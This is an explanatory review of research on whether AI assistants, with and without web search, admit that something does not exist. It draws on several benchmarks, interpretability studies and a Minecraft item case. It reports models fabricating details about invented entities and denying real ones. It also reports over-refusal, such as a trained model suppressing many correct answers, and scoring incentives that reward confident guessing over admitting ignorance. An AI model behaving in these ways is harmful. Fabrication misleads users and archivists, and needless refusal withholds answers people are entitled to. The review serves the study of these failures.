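# Do AI assistants with web search reliably say when something does not exist?

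## What a correct answer about a nonexistent thing looks like

People sometimes ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about things that do not exist, like a book with a half-remembered title or a court case that another chatbot made up. The assistant can state that there is no such thing, report that it found nothing, or describe the thing as though it were real. Many assistants can now search the web before they answer. Published measurements conflict on whether web search makes the first two responses more likely, partly because researchers define a correct answer differently.

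### How an assistant arrives at an answer

Without search, a model answers from its parametric memory, meaning what it can recall from the numerical weights set during training. Researchers call this closed-book answering. The model computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. It looks nothing up at any step, and a name that never occurred in the training text does not trigger an error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for invented content, gives the example of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. The training data holds nothing about the shop, yet the model in the example describes its unique collection of novels. According to the paper, a model may fill a gap in its training data with made-up material when it fails to recognize the gap.

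Parametric memory also has an end date, the knowledge cut-off, after which the training data contains little or nothing. Bang and colleagues distinguish the errors this causes from invention. A model with a cut-off of September 2023 may name Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, although Paris held the Games in 2024. That answer is out of date but agrees with the training data, so it needs a different remedy from the Storyhouse case.

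An assistant with web search can search one or more times before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for search in Claude, the model first decides whether the question needs a search. It searches for recent events, prices, and people or products that might have changed, but answers questions about established facts directly. If the model searches, it writes a query, and the search service returns a list of pages with their titles, addresses and contents. The model reads them and either searches again or answers with citations. In the documentation's example, the model looks up when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born with the query "claude shannon birth date", receives his Wikipedia page, and answers 30 April 1916. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches. A search that runs properly but matches nothing returns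 an empty list, while a problem such as an exceeded rate limit returns an error.

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), a paper on training models to search, sets out the same loop formally. At step t the model has a history H_t, which contains the user's question q and every earlier action a and set of documents d:

H_t = (q, a_0, d_0, a_1, d_1, …, a_{t−1}, d_{t−1})

The model generates its next action from this history. If the action is a search, the search engine returns the documents it ranks as most relevant, and these are added to the history. If the action is an answer, the loop ends. Ranking by relevance only compares the available documents, so a page can rank first without being about the thing in the question. The loop has no separate action for giving up, so "I found nothing" is one of many possible answers the model could write.

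Much of the research uses a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web, so researchers can check what a search could have found. Retrieval means fetching passages from a collection or the web and placing them in the model's input. When the model then generates an answer, the process is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Single-shot retrieval fetches passages once, while iterative retrieval lets the model run more rounds. Results from a fixed collection may not hold on the live web, where new pages appear every day and no researcher has removed the misleading ones.

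### Five kinds of referent and four kinds of response

A name's referent is the thing it names, if there is one. To judge an assistant's reply, it helps to sort referents into five kinds. The first is well known, like Claude Shannon. The second is real but obscure, so a model may have seen the name only a few times. The third is real but newer than both the model's training data and the documents it can search.

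The fourth group consists of things that never existed. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, generated more than 60,000 names for such things by recombining pieces of real names. For instance, "Methods in Intelligent Human" is an invented counterpart to the real conference title "Computational Methods in Systems Biology". They kept a name only if it had no exact match in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). So even the researchers' label of "nonexistent" rests on finding no match in a very large search.

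The last group is things that never existed but are described on web pages. The volunteer-run wiki for the video game Minecraft has a page on features that the developer announced but never added, and pages on proposed creatures that lost a player vote. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) removed such pages from the document collection for *DECLINECRAFT*, a test built from that wiki. The pages remain on the live web, where an assistant may well retrieve a detailed description of something that is not in the game.

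The responses fall into four types. A correct answer gives the requested information. An abstention gives no answer, as in "I found nothing" or "my sources do not settle this". A denial is a claim that the thing does not exist or that the question assumes something false. A fabrication describes a nonexistent thing as real or gives an answer without support. Saying "there is no such thing" requires far more evidence than saying "I found nothing", which describes only the search.

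The wording of a question affects how hard it is for an assistant to say that something doesn't exist. Some of Jung and Gonen's questions take the form "Is there anything called X?", which an assistant can simply answer "no". Others ask when X was first introduced. If X is invented, that question rests on a false premise, that X exists, and a correct reply has to reject the premise instead of giving a date.

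| Kind of referent | Example | Right response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Claude Shannon | Correct answer | Needless abstention |
| Real but obscure | The conference Computational Methods in Systems Biology | Correct answer if memory or search supplies it; otherwise abstention | Denial or a guess |
| Real but newer than the sources | Copper horse armor, with sources that end in March 2025 | Abstention | Denial or a guess |
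| Never existed | The Storyhouse bookstore in Hong Kong | Denial if the sources would have covered it; otherwise abstention | Fabrication |
| Never existed, but web pages describe it | A Minecraft feature that the developer announced and never added | Denial that explains what the pages describe | Fabrication that repeats the pages |

The assistant does not know which row it is in. If it finds no trace of Storyhouse or copper horse armor, it has much the same evidence in both cases, even though only copper horse armor exists. To decide whether to say that something does not exist, it could consider how likely the search was to find the thing if it existed.

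Some replies are hard to classify. Thakur and colleagues count a reply as a denial if it opens with "I do not know the answer" but then states that the item does not exist. A reply that says the assistant would need to know whether the item exists counts as an abstention, because it expresses doubt without asserting anything. A reply that admits the sources lack the information but offers a similar item's value as the likely answer counts as an answer. Three human annotators labeled 70 responses for the study. Nine responses combined an abstention with a denial, and seven of those were labeled denials by at least two annotators. The distinction is therefore workable, although people sometimes disagree about where it lies.

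In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) instruct the grading model to accept "pointing out the issues in the user's questions" as a form of abstention. A flat denial can pass under that rule, but Thakur and colleagues count it as a failure. Abstention rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies treat denials the same way.

### The case of copper horse armor

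Minecraft's developer, Mojang, regularly adds items to the game. Before 29 July 2025, horses could wear leather, iron, gold or diamond armor. That day, Mojang added copper horse armor in a test version, according to the release notes, *Minecraft Java Edition Snapshot 25w31a*. The wiki's page on the item dates from the same day. The item also appears in *Minecraft Java Edition 1.21.9*, the notes to the full release.

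Thakur and colleagues asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides, and limited retrieval to the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. The question came wrapped in a short scene about a player leaping a fence gate on horseback, which steers the search toward pages on horses and their armor. Those pages list the four older materials with their values. None mentions copper. The reference answer is 4 points. (Mojang's notes give the same figure under the label "armor toughness".)

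Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages did not contain the answer. It added that it "would need to know if copper horse armor exists in the game", since the text listed only the other four variants. Abstaining was the right response given those sources.

Qwen3 32B, from Alibaba, was given the same kind of retrieved passages and wrote out its reasoning before replying. Its reply was that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points, and it added that golden horse armor provides 7, in case the user had meant that. Copper horse armor does exist, so both the denial and the 0 are wrong, and the user had not asked about golden horse armor.

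Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fabricated a value of 8 points when it answered without retrieved passages. The same model abstained when it had retrieved passages in its input, so the error depended on both the model and the set-up.

Thakur and colleagues reject the denial "no such item" because users ask their questions after the sources end, and absence from an old copy of the wiki does not establish absence from the present game. A player who has just seen the item on screen will shrug off the mistake, but a program that takes the reply as its input may not notice that the denial has no support. The denial would have been true on 31 March 2025, however, and a player who has misremembered a name learns more from it than from a statement about the limits of the sources. An assistant may not have to choose between the two. Gemma's reply listed the variants it did find, which gave a player with a wrong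 name most of what a denial would have given, without asserting anything false.

An assistant with live web access could have reached the wiki's current page, and the right response would then have been "4 points". Whether something is newer than the sources depends on which sources the assistant can use. The same item can move from the third row of the table to the second, or even the first, once the sources are updated.

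### The rates that matter

No single number can describe how well a system handles all five kinds of referent. At least three are necessary:

- The fabrication rate on nonexistent referents is the share of questions about things that never existed to which the system responds as though they were real.
- The wrongful denial rate is the share of questions about real things to which the system responds that they do not exist.
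- The over-refusal rate is the share of questions that the system could have answered, but to which it responds with an abstention or a denial.

Jung and Gonen report a version of the fabrication rate that they call the "hallucination rate". It is the share of questions about invented names on which the assistant does not abstain. Using invented names makes grading simple, because any information the assistant gives about the thing is wrong by definition. But because the test includes no real things, it cannot detect wrongful denials or over-refusals.

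A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose four systems take a test of 200 questions: 100 about invented names, 80 about real things that the systems' sources cover, and 20 about real things newer than those sources.

| System | Fabrication on invented names | Wrongful denial of real things | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replies "I found nothing" | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
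| Always replies "there is no such thing" | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Always supplies an answer | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 80 |
| Tells the cases apart, with some errors | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 8 of 80 |

On invented names alone, the first two systems score perfectly, and the fourth, the only one anyone would want to use, scores lower than both. Adding the wrongful denial rate reveals the second system's errors but not the first's, because answering "I found nothing" doesn't count as denying that something exists. Only the over-refusal rate shows that the first system is useless. All three rates still miss the third system's fabrications about real things, like Llama's 8 armor points, which it produces when it guesses at the 20 newer things. To catch these, a test has to include questions that can prompt them.

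Real models show milder forms of the same problem. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones, so part of their apparent caution was indiscriminate. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. With single-shot retrieval from the frozen wiki, it abstained on 89.3% of the questions that its sources could not answer, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from. It also abstained on 395 of the 700 questions that the wiki did answer. The starting model averaged 43.2% accuracy on those 395, so the extra training suppressed many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

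## How models answer about invented things from memory alone

Some people now search the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for documents that a chatbot made up. The ICRC's *Important notice* warns that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. The inventions include a "Journal of International Relief" and an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository", according to Vergano's Scientific American article *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. According to the notice, chatbots exist to generate content, so "they cannot indicate that no information exists".

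Researchers can test that claim by making up a name, asking a model about it from memory alone, and checking whether the model describes the invented thing. If the notice were literally true, every model would describe it every time. In one detailed test, models did so between 7% and 86% of the time, depending on the model.

### The HalluLens test

That test is NonExistentRefusal, one of the tasks that Bang and colleagues built for HalluLens. It uses two sets of names.

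For the first set, the researchers took real names from a database of more than 145,000 records of animals, plants and microbes, and from a list of 250,000 medicines. They swapped words between the names and kept a combination only if the source list did not contain it. The resulting 8,000 names, such as the supposed animal "Penapis lusitanica", are split evenly among animals, plants, bacteria and medicines.

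For the second set, two language models brainstormed names for made-up businesses, events and products, and a third combined their suggestions. Three models took turns in these roles, because a model often recognizes that a name it generated is fictional. The researchers then searched the web for every name to confirm that nothing by that name existed. The set has 1,950 names, including the Storyhouse bookstore and a printer brand called JetPrintIMIO.

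Each name goes into one of ten prompts that assume the thing exists, such as "Can you describe the …?" Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judges whether the reply treats the thing as real. The false acceptance rate is the share of replies that do. Abstaining and denying that the thing exists both count as successes. The judge agreed with human assessments 94.77% of the time.

Under this rule, a reply that describes an invented thing as real fails even if it hedges. A Claude model described the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. The rule is more lenient with refusals. Gemma models decline to give information about any medicine, real or invented, so their refusals to answer about medicines are not evidence that they recognized an invented name.

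The table shows seven of the 13 models. All of them date from 2024, so the scores do not show how current assistants perform. The last column comes from a companion task of 5,000 short questions with answers in Wikipedia. That task counts only abstentions as refusals, and it counts a reply that disputes the question as an attempted answer.

| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted model-generated names | Average | Refused Wikipedia questions |
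|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 13.2% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% | 24.0% | 52.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 36.9% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 40.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 42.3% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 86.4% | 7.8% |

All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than model-generated ones. One likely reason is that every word in a mixed name comes from a real name. An invented beetle's name looks no stranger to a model than the names of the many real beetles that appeared only once or twice in its training data.

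The low acceptance rates are less impressive when read alongside the last column. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented names, but it also declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions. Some of those refusals were probably right, since a model can't always recall a fact that was in its training data. GPT-4o declined only 4% and got 53% right, the best result of the 13 models, but it accepted 42% of the invented names. No model had both a false acceptance rate below 25% and a refusal rate below 50%.

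### Results for newer models

Results for 2025 and 2026 models come from tests with different rules. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) is the closest comparison, because it ran NonExistentRefusal itself on two small models. Ling-mini-2.0, which writes one word after another as most models do, accepted 80.20% of the names, close to Mistral 7B's rate. LLaDA2.0-mini accepted 39.25%. It is a diffusion model, which fills in and revises stretches of text instead of writing strictly from left to right.

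The difference between them may have little to do with knowledge. Of LLaDA's 1,215 refusals, 564 used the stock phrase "As of now, there is no…" and 297 used "It appears there may be a misunderstanding…". The paper leaves open whether LLaDA estimates its own uncertainty better or just learned a stronger tendency to refuse.

In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen tested far more models, 21 in total. The most capable was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025 and is no longer a current flagship. Here too, a reply that denies the thing exists counts as a success. The next table gives the share of replies that treated an invented event, creative work or place as real, for a subset of about 1,000 names.

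| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When did it start? | Where did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

The form of the question strongly affects how some models answer. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost never confirmed that an invented thing exists when asked directly. When asked where the thing was, as if it existed, the model accepted that premise two times out of three. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally badly on all four forms of the question. On invented technical terms, however, it wrongly confirmed existence only 2.8% of the time but supplied a meaning 35% of the time.

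Larger models are not necessarily more reliable. Alibaba's Qwen 3 model with 14 billion parameters answered 16.1% of the "where" questions as if the invented thing existed, while the version with 32 billion did so for 43.1%.

Replies that pass can still mislead. The judge accepts a reply saying that an invented thing has no recorded date or location, even though this implies that the thing is real. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained false information about a related subject.

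In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues report much lower rates for the best models. They asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of 200 invented bacterial names as limited, moderate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also offered "NA" for no information. The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of prompts, and the weakest in about 65%. If claims of limited knowledge also count as errors, the rates range from roughly 0.5% to 92%.

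However, picking a label from a short list is easier than declining in free text, because the list includes "no information" as an ordinary option. A user who simply asks about a bacterium doesn't mention that option. A model can therefore score nearly perfectly on this test and worse on PhantomBench.

Models still differ widely in how readily they decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked models about real people, many of them little known. Some models often replied "unknown", while others, which the paper calls "fluent hallucinators", always produced a confident-looking biography. On coding requests, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) recorded refusal rates from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. That paper counts any reply without usable code as a refusal, so its figures measure how readily models decline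 in general, not whether they recognize invented names.

### How familiarity can trigger an answer

Models decline to answer about some unknown names but describe others. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, have proposed that this depends on whether the name seems familiar.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to a review of the paper, the model has a "default refusal" circuit that treats names as unfamiliar by default. Internal features that respond to known entities, such as Michael Jordan, suppress this circuit and allow the model to answer. An invented name could therefore switch off the refusal if it resembles real names closely enough to activate those features, even though the model has no facts about it to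 recall.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found signals of this kind in three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many components, only a few of which are active at once. For each component they calculated a separation score:

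separation = (share of unknown things on which it is active) − (share of known things on which it is active)

A component with a high score detects unknown names. The best detectors were in the middle layers of the model and worked for all four kinds of thing. One responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men", a film that does not exist, so a detector can respond to an unknown name even when it closely resembles a famous one.

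To find out whether these components actually control refusals, Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's internal state x as it processed a question:

x_new = x + αd

When the chat version of Gemma 2 2B was asked 100 questions about unknown things, strengthening the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100%. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply.

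Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, the unaltered model declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but the altered model made something up. All these effects were weaker in the two larger models.

The experiments show that a familiarity signal can control refusals in small models. They do not measure how often a plausible invented name triggers the signal in ordinary use, and other evidence on that is mixed. SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal text, treated 89.7% of PhantomBench's invented legal terms as real, compared with 63.8% for its general counterpart. Exposure to legal vocabulary may have made the invented combinations seem familiar. But MedGemma, which has extra medical training, treated 47.2% of invented medical terms as real, compared with 90.1% for its general counterpart.

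### Why training rewards a guess

Even a model that registers a name as unfamiliar may have learned to answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being correct, the expected scores are:

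guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore earns a higher score on average whenever p is above zero. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model knows the answers to 60 and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the other 40. If it always guesses, it will average 64 points and 36 wrong answers. If it admits ignorance on those 40, it gets 60 points and no wrong answers, and ranks lower.

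A penalty for errors would change this. If a wrong answer loses k points, a guess earns an average of p − k(1 − p) points, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a one-point penalty, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A three-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular leaderboards and found only one evaluation, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward scores that guide training. If a plausible fabrication earns a higher reward than admitting ignorance, training reinforces the fabrication.

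This arithmetic does not apply directly to invented things. No guess about Storyhouse's collection can be correct, so p is zero and guessing scores the same as "I don't know". But a model that learns to guess on answerable questions may, out of habit, also guess about things that don't exist.

Two of Meta's models in the HalluLens table fit this account. Llama 3.3 70B refused far fewer Wikipedia questions than Llama 3.1 70B and answered more of them correctly (39.8% against 30.1%), so it is the better model by the usual scoring. But it also accepted 40.8% of the invented names, compared with 24.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison can't show that scoring pressure caused the change. Developers can also counter that pressure, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that the makers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 deliberately trained them to decline some questions.

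Training a model to reason, or write out intermediate steps before it answers, seems to make the problem worse. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions where a model should abstain, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. These questions include missing details and matters of opinion as well as false premises, so the figure isn't specific to nonexistent things.

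The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 models after successive stages of training. Training on example answers and preference data mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced it.

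Longer reasoning can help. On PhantomBench, GPT-OSS treated invented entities as real in 56.2% of "when" questions at its low reasoning setting, but 38.0% at medium. Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison of paired models is better evidence about the training itself, because both models in each pair started from the same model.

### What memory cannot distinguish

Better scoring could make models more willing to decline, but it would not help them work out from memory why a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues ran their detectors on 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cut-offs. Although the songs are real, the "unknown" components were more active on them and the "known" components less active, the same pattern as for names the models could recall nothing about.

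Jung and Gonen observed something similar in the models' replies when they compared invented names with rare real names (at most 15 matches in their text collection) and common real names (at least 500). Across 64 combinations of model, question form and type of name, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented names correlated strongly with the rate for rare names (0.755) and only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.322). A model that rarely declines to describe an invented festival will probably also make things up about a small real one.

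So a model relying on memory alone has grounds to say "I don't know of it" but seldom to say that something doesn't exist. HalluLens counts LLaDA's stock phrase "As of now, there is no…" as a success only because every name in the task is invented. The same phrase would be wrong about copper horse armor, which exists.

The Red Cross notice is wrong that chatbots cannot admit ignorance, since some do so most of the time. It is closer to the truth that they cannot tell whether information exists, because a paper file that nobody has digitized or written about leaves no more trace in a model's training data than a file a chatbot invented.

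Archivists can at least search for a document, but that takes time, and a failed search may only mean that the citation is incomplete or that another institution holds the document. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, some of them with invented citations. Sarah Falls, who leads its work with researchers, told Vergano that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

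## The case that search makes negative answers more reliable

A model that answers from memory cannot look things up in its training data. If a user asks about copper horse armor, the model can rely at best on how familiar the name is, which does not distinguish invented items from new or obscure ones.

Retrieval turns the problem into a reading task. The wiki's passages on horse armor list four materials, so the model can compare them with the name in the question and find that copper is missing. It can then accurately report that "these pages cover horse armor but do not mention copper," which the user can check against the text, whereas a model without passages can only report on its own memory.

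Search should also help by supplying facts about real but obscure things that the model cannot recall. An assistant that finds most real things has less reason to guess or decline to answer. When it does say "I found nothing", that is stronger evidence that the thing does not exist than the same answer from an assistant that gives it often.

DECLINECRAFT tests this view most directly by comparing the same models with and without retrieved passages. It uses a frozen copy of the Minecraft wiki, not the live web.

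### How DECLINECRAFT creates gaps on purpose

Thakur and colleagues needed questions that a model could not answer from memory or from its documents. To write them, they collected two dated versions of the wiki. The tested models could search only the older version, which holds 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, cut into 11,612 passages. The researchers used the newer version, which holds 170 pages that volunteers created between April 2025 and September 2026, only as a source of facts to ask about.

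A language model wrote the questions. For each unanswerable one, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The model read three random passages from the older wiki and wrote a short scene about a player.
2. A search picked out a passage from the newer wiki that resembled the scene.
3. The model listed facts in that passage that the closest older passages did not state, and the program chose one at random.
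4. The model wrote a question with that fact as its answer and added it to the scene.

A second model then searched the older wiki and rejected the question if it found an answer there. Answerable questions went through the same steps, but their facts came from the older wiki and the second model had to confirm that the answer was there. The finished test has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

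Because both groups of questions came from the same procedure, a model could not easily spot the unanswerable ones by their style. The researchers also dropped questions with giveaway words such as "new" or "recently". They then trained a simple classifier to predict a question's group from its phrasing, with the item names removed. It scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some developers do not publish a knowledge cut-off, so their models might have read the newer pages in training. To check, Thakur and colleagues scored the models' closed-book answers to the unanswerable questions. GPT-OSS 120B did best, at 19.8%, although its training data ends in June 2024, before any of the newer pages existed. Its correct answers were probably guesses based on how older items work, so the other models' scores, which were no higher, are not evidence that they had learned the newer pages.

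### What the models received and how judges scored them

In the single-shot condition, each question arrived with five passages from the older wiki. One search method matched words and another compared meanings. Each ranked its best 20 passages, and the program added up a score for every passage:

score = 1 / (60 + rank by words) + 1 / (60 + rank by meaning)

A passage that appears on only one list gets only one of the two terms. A passage ranked 20th on both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, which is higher than the 1/61, or about 0.016, for a passage ranked first on a single list. The formula uses only ranks, so the search always returns five passages, however poorly they match. The model gets no signal that the search failed and has to detect from the passages that copper is missing.

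The researchers tested 27 models. They ran 13 of them twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, for a total of 40 configurations. Another model classified every reply to an unanswerable question as an abstention, a denial or an answer. The "correct abstention rate" counts only abstentions as correct, so a denial is a failure. On a sample of 70 replies, the classifying model's labels matched the majority label from human annotators 96% of the time.

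For the answerable questions, three other models scored each reply 1, 0.5 or 0 against a reference answer. An abstention earned 0, so no system could do well on both measures by declining every question.

### Abstention and accuracy rose together

The mean correct abstention rate rose from 17.1% closed-book to 56.4% with single-shot retrieval. Thakur and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the change by looking at the questions on which a configuration abstained in only one condition. If the retrieved passages made no difference, about as many questions should switch in each direction. In 38 of the 40 configurations, significantly more switched toward abstention, and none shifted significantly the other way.

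Retrieval reduced two errors in replies to unanswerable questions. Denials that an item existed fell from 32.4% to 13.8% of replies, and answers that made up its properties fell from about 50% to 30%. Models more often admitted that they lacked the information.

One question was about the types of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after March 2025. Answering from memory, GPT-OSS 120B gave three made-up types, including a "Charged" one that appears when lightning strikes a normal cube. The real creature has twelve types, and its type depends on the block it absorbs. When given five passages that did not mention the creature, the same model answered that the context did not contain the answer.

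Accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 24.3% to 68.5%, and models attempted more of those questions (97.3%, up from 90.6%). The extra abstentions were therefore not part of a general tendency to refuse. The attempt rate does not reveal wrongful denials of documented items, because it counts them as attempts. But accuracy counts them as wrong, and it nearly tripled.

| Configuration | Abstained, closed-book | Abstained, with passages | Accuracy, closed-book | Accuracy, with passages |
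|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 6.0% | 83.3% | 33.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 26.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 54.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 37.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning off | 49.0% | 44.7% | 16.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 33.0% | 35.0% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 22.5% | 72.0% |
| Mean of all 40 | 17.1% | 56.4% | 24.3% | 68.5% |

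Qwen3 30B is the only configuration whose abstention rate fell. When it answered from memory, it often declined questions of all kinds, including almost a quarter of the answerable ones. With passages, it attempted 99% of the answerable questions.

Suppose a developer will accept only a system that attempts at least 95% of answerable questions. Without retrieval, the best abstention rate among such systems is 21.0%. With it, the best is Gemma 4 31B's 83.3%. (That figure may flatter the model a little, since Gemma 4 31B was also the checker that rejected questions it thought the old pages could answer.)

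### How much the passages explain

The two conditions differed in the wording of the refusal as well as in the passages. Each prompt supplied a sentence for the model to refuse with if it lacked the answer. The closed-book sentence began "I do not know the answer", while the other began "The provided context does not contain the answer". A model may be more likely to refuse when the sentence is about the context rather than its own knowledge, and some of the 39-point rise could come from that. The experiment does not separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the passages.

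The second sentence makes sense only when there is retrieved context to describe, so the wording is partly a benefit of retrieval itself. But users of an ordinary assistant seldom write a refusal for it to copy, and the absolute rates could be quite different for a model that has to say "I found nothing" without being given the words.

Even with the passages in their input, configurations handled an average of only 56.4% of the unanswerable questions correctly, and Qwen3-Next mishandled 87%. Letting models request more rounds of passages lost part of the gain, and the effect of reasoning varied by model once passages were present. These results are still consistent with the view that search helps, because models did better with retrieval in almost every comparison. But they don't guarantee that an assistant with documents will admit when the documents lack the answer.

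The test may also be harder than everyday use in one respect. Every question opens with a scene about something else in the game, and for 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned a passage used to write that scene. When the researchers removed the scenes for ten models, the mean abstention rate with passages rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, with an increase for every model.

### New items are not invented items

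DECLINECRAFT is designed to contain no invented things. Its unanswerable questions concern real items that are newer than the sources, and the researchers deleted 21 questions by hand because they mentioned things like "steel" or a creeper armed with a diamond sword. So the test measures behavior toward the third kind of referent, things that are real but too new, and does not directly measure behavior toward the fourth, things that never existed.

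For a model with only the old wiki, though, the two cases are much the same, since neither copper horse armor nor an invented "obsidian saddle" appears in the passages. If the model abstains because a name is missing, it should abstain for both. This is an inference, and it could be wrong if invented names sound more or less plausible than real ones.

The scoring would also have to change, because when the thing never existed, a denial is true even if the model had weak grounds for it. Thakur and colleagues also report results under a lenient rule that accepts denials as well as abstentions. Under that rule, retrieval raises the mean from 49.5% to 70.2% and significantly improves 32 configurations. The gain is about 21 points, compared with 39 when only abstentions count. The lenient result is the better guide for someone who mainly wants an assistant not to describe imaginary things.

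### Evidence from the live web

Minecraft's wiki is an unusually convenient source because it covers one subject in detail and keeps dated copies of every page. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that documents in other fields may contain more errors or get fewer updates. On the live web, a search can also return pages that repeat the mistake in the question.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models with real web search, although on a different task. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model then played the user and asked follow-up questions, so that each conversation had three turns. To limit costs, they scored 100 conversations in each of the first three subjects and all 200 in programming.

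Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging system picked out up to five claims from each reply, searched the web for the sources and read them in full where it could. A claim counts as an error in either of two cases:

- The cited source does not exist, or its details do not match a real one.
- The source exists but does not support what the model says about it.

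One model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but said that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. In programming, a whole reply counts as an error if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist, such as a package or function. A model's admission that it could not verify something does not count as an error.

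Fan and colleagues compared search with no search for two models, both from late 2025. The figures are error rates, so lower is better.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
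| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average error rate for Claude and cut it by almost a third for GPT-5.2. However, the error rate was slightly higher with search in two of the eight comparisons, Claude on programming and GPT-5.2 on legal questions.

These are rates of fabrication in general. The questions come from real papers, guidelines and legal material, so a model could get a perfect score without ever having to say that something does not exist. Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with invented artworks, papers and places, such as "Mount Everbriar". Models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones, but the paper does not compare results with and without search for those questions.

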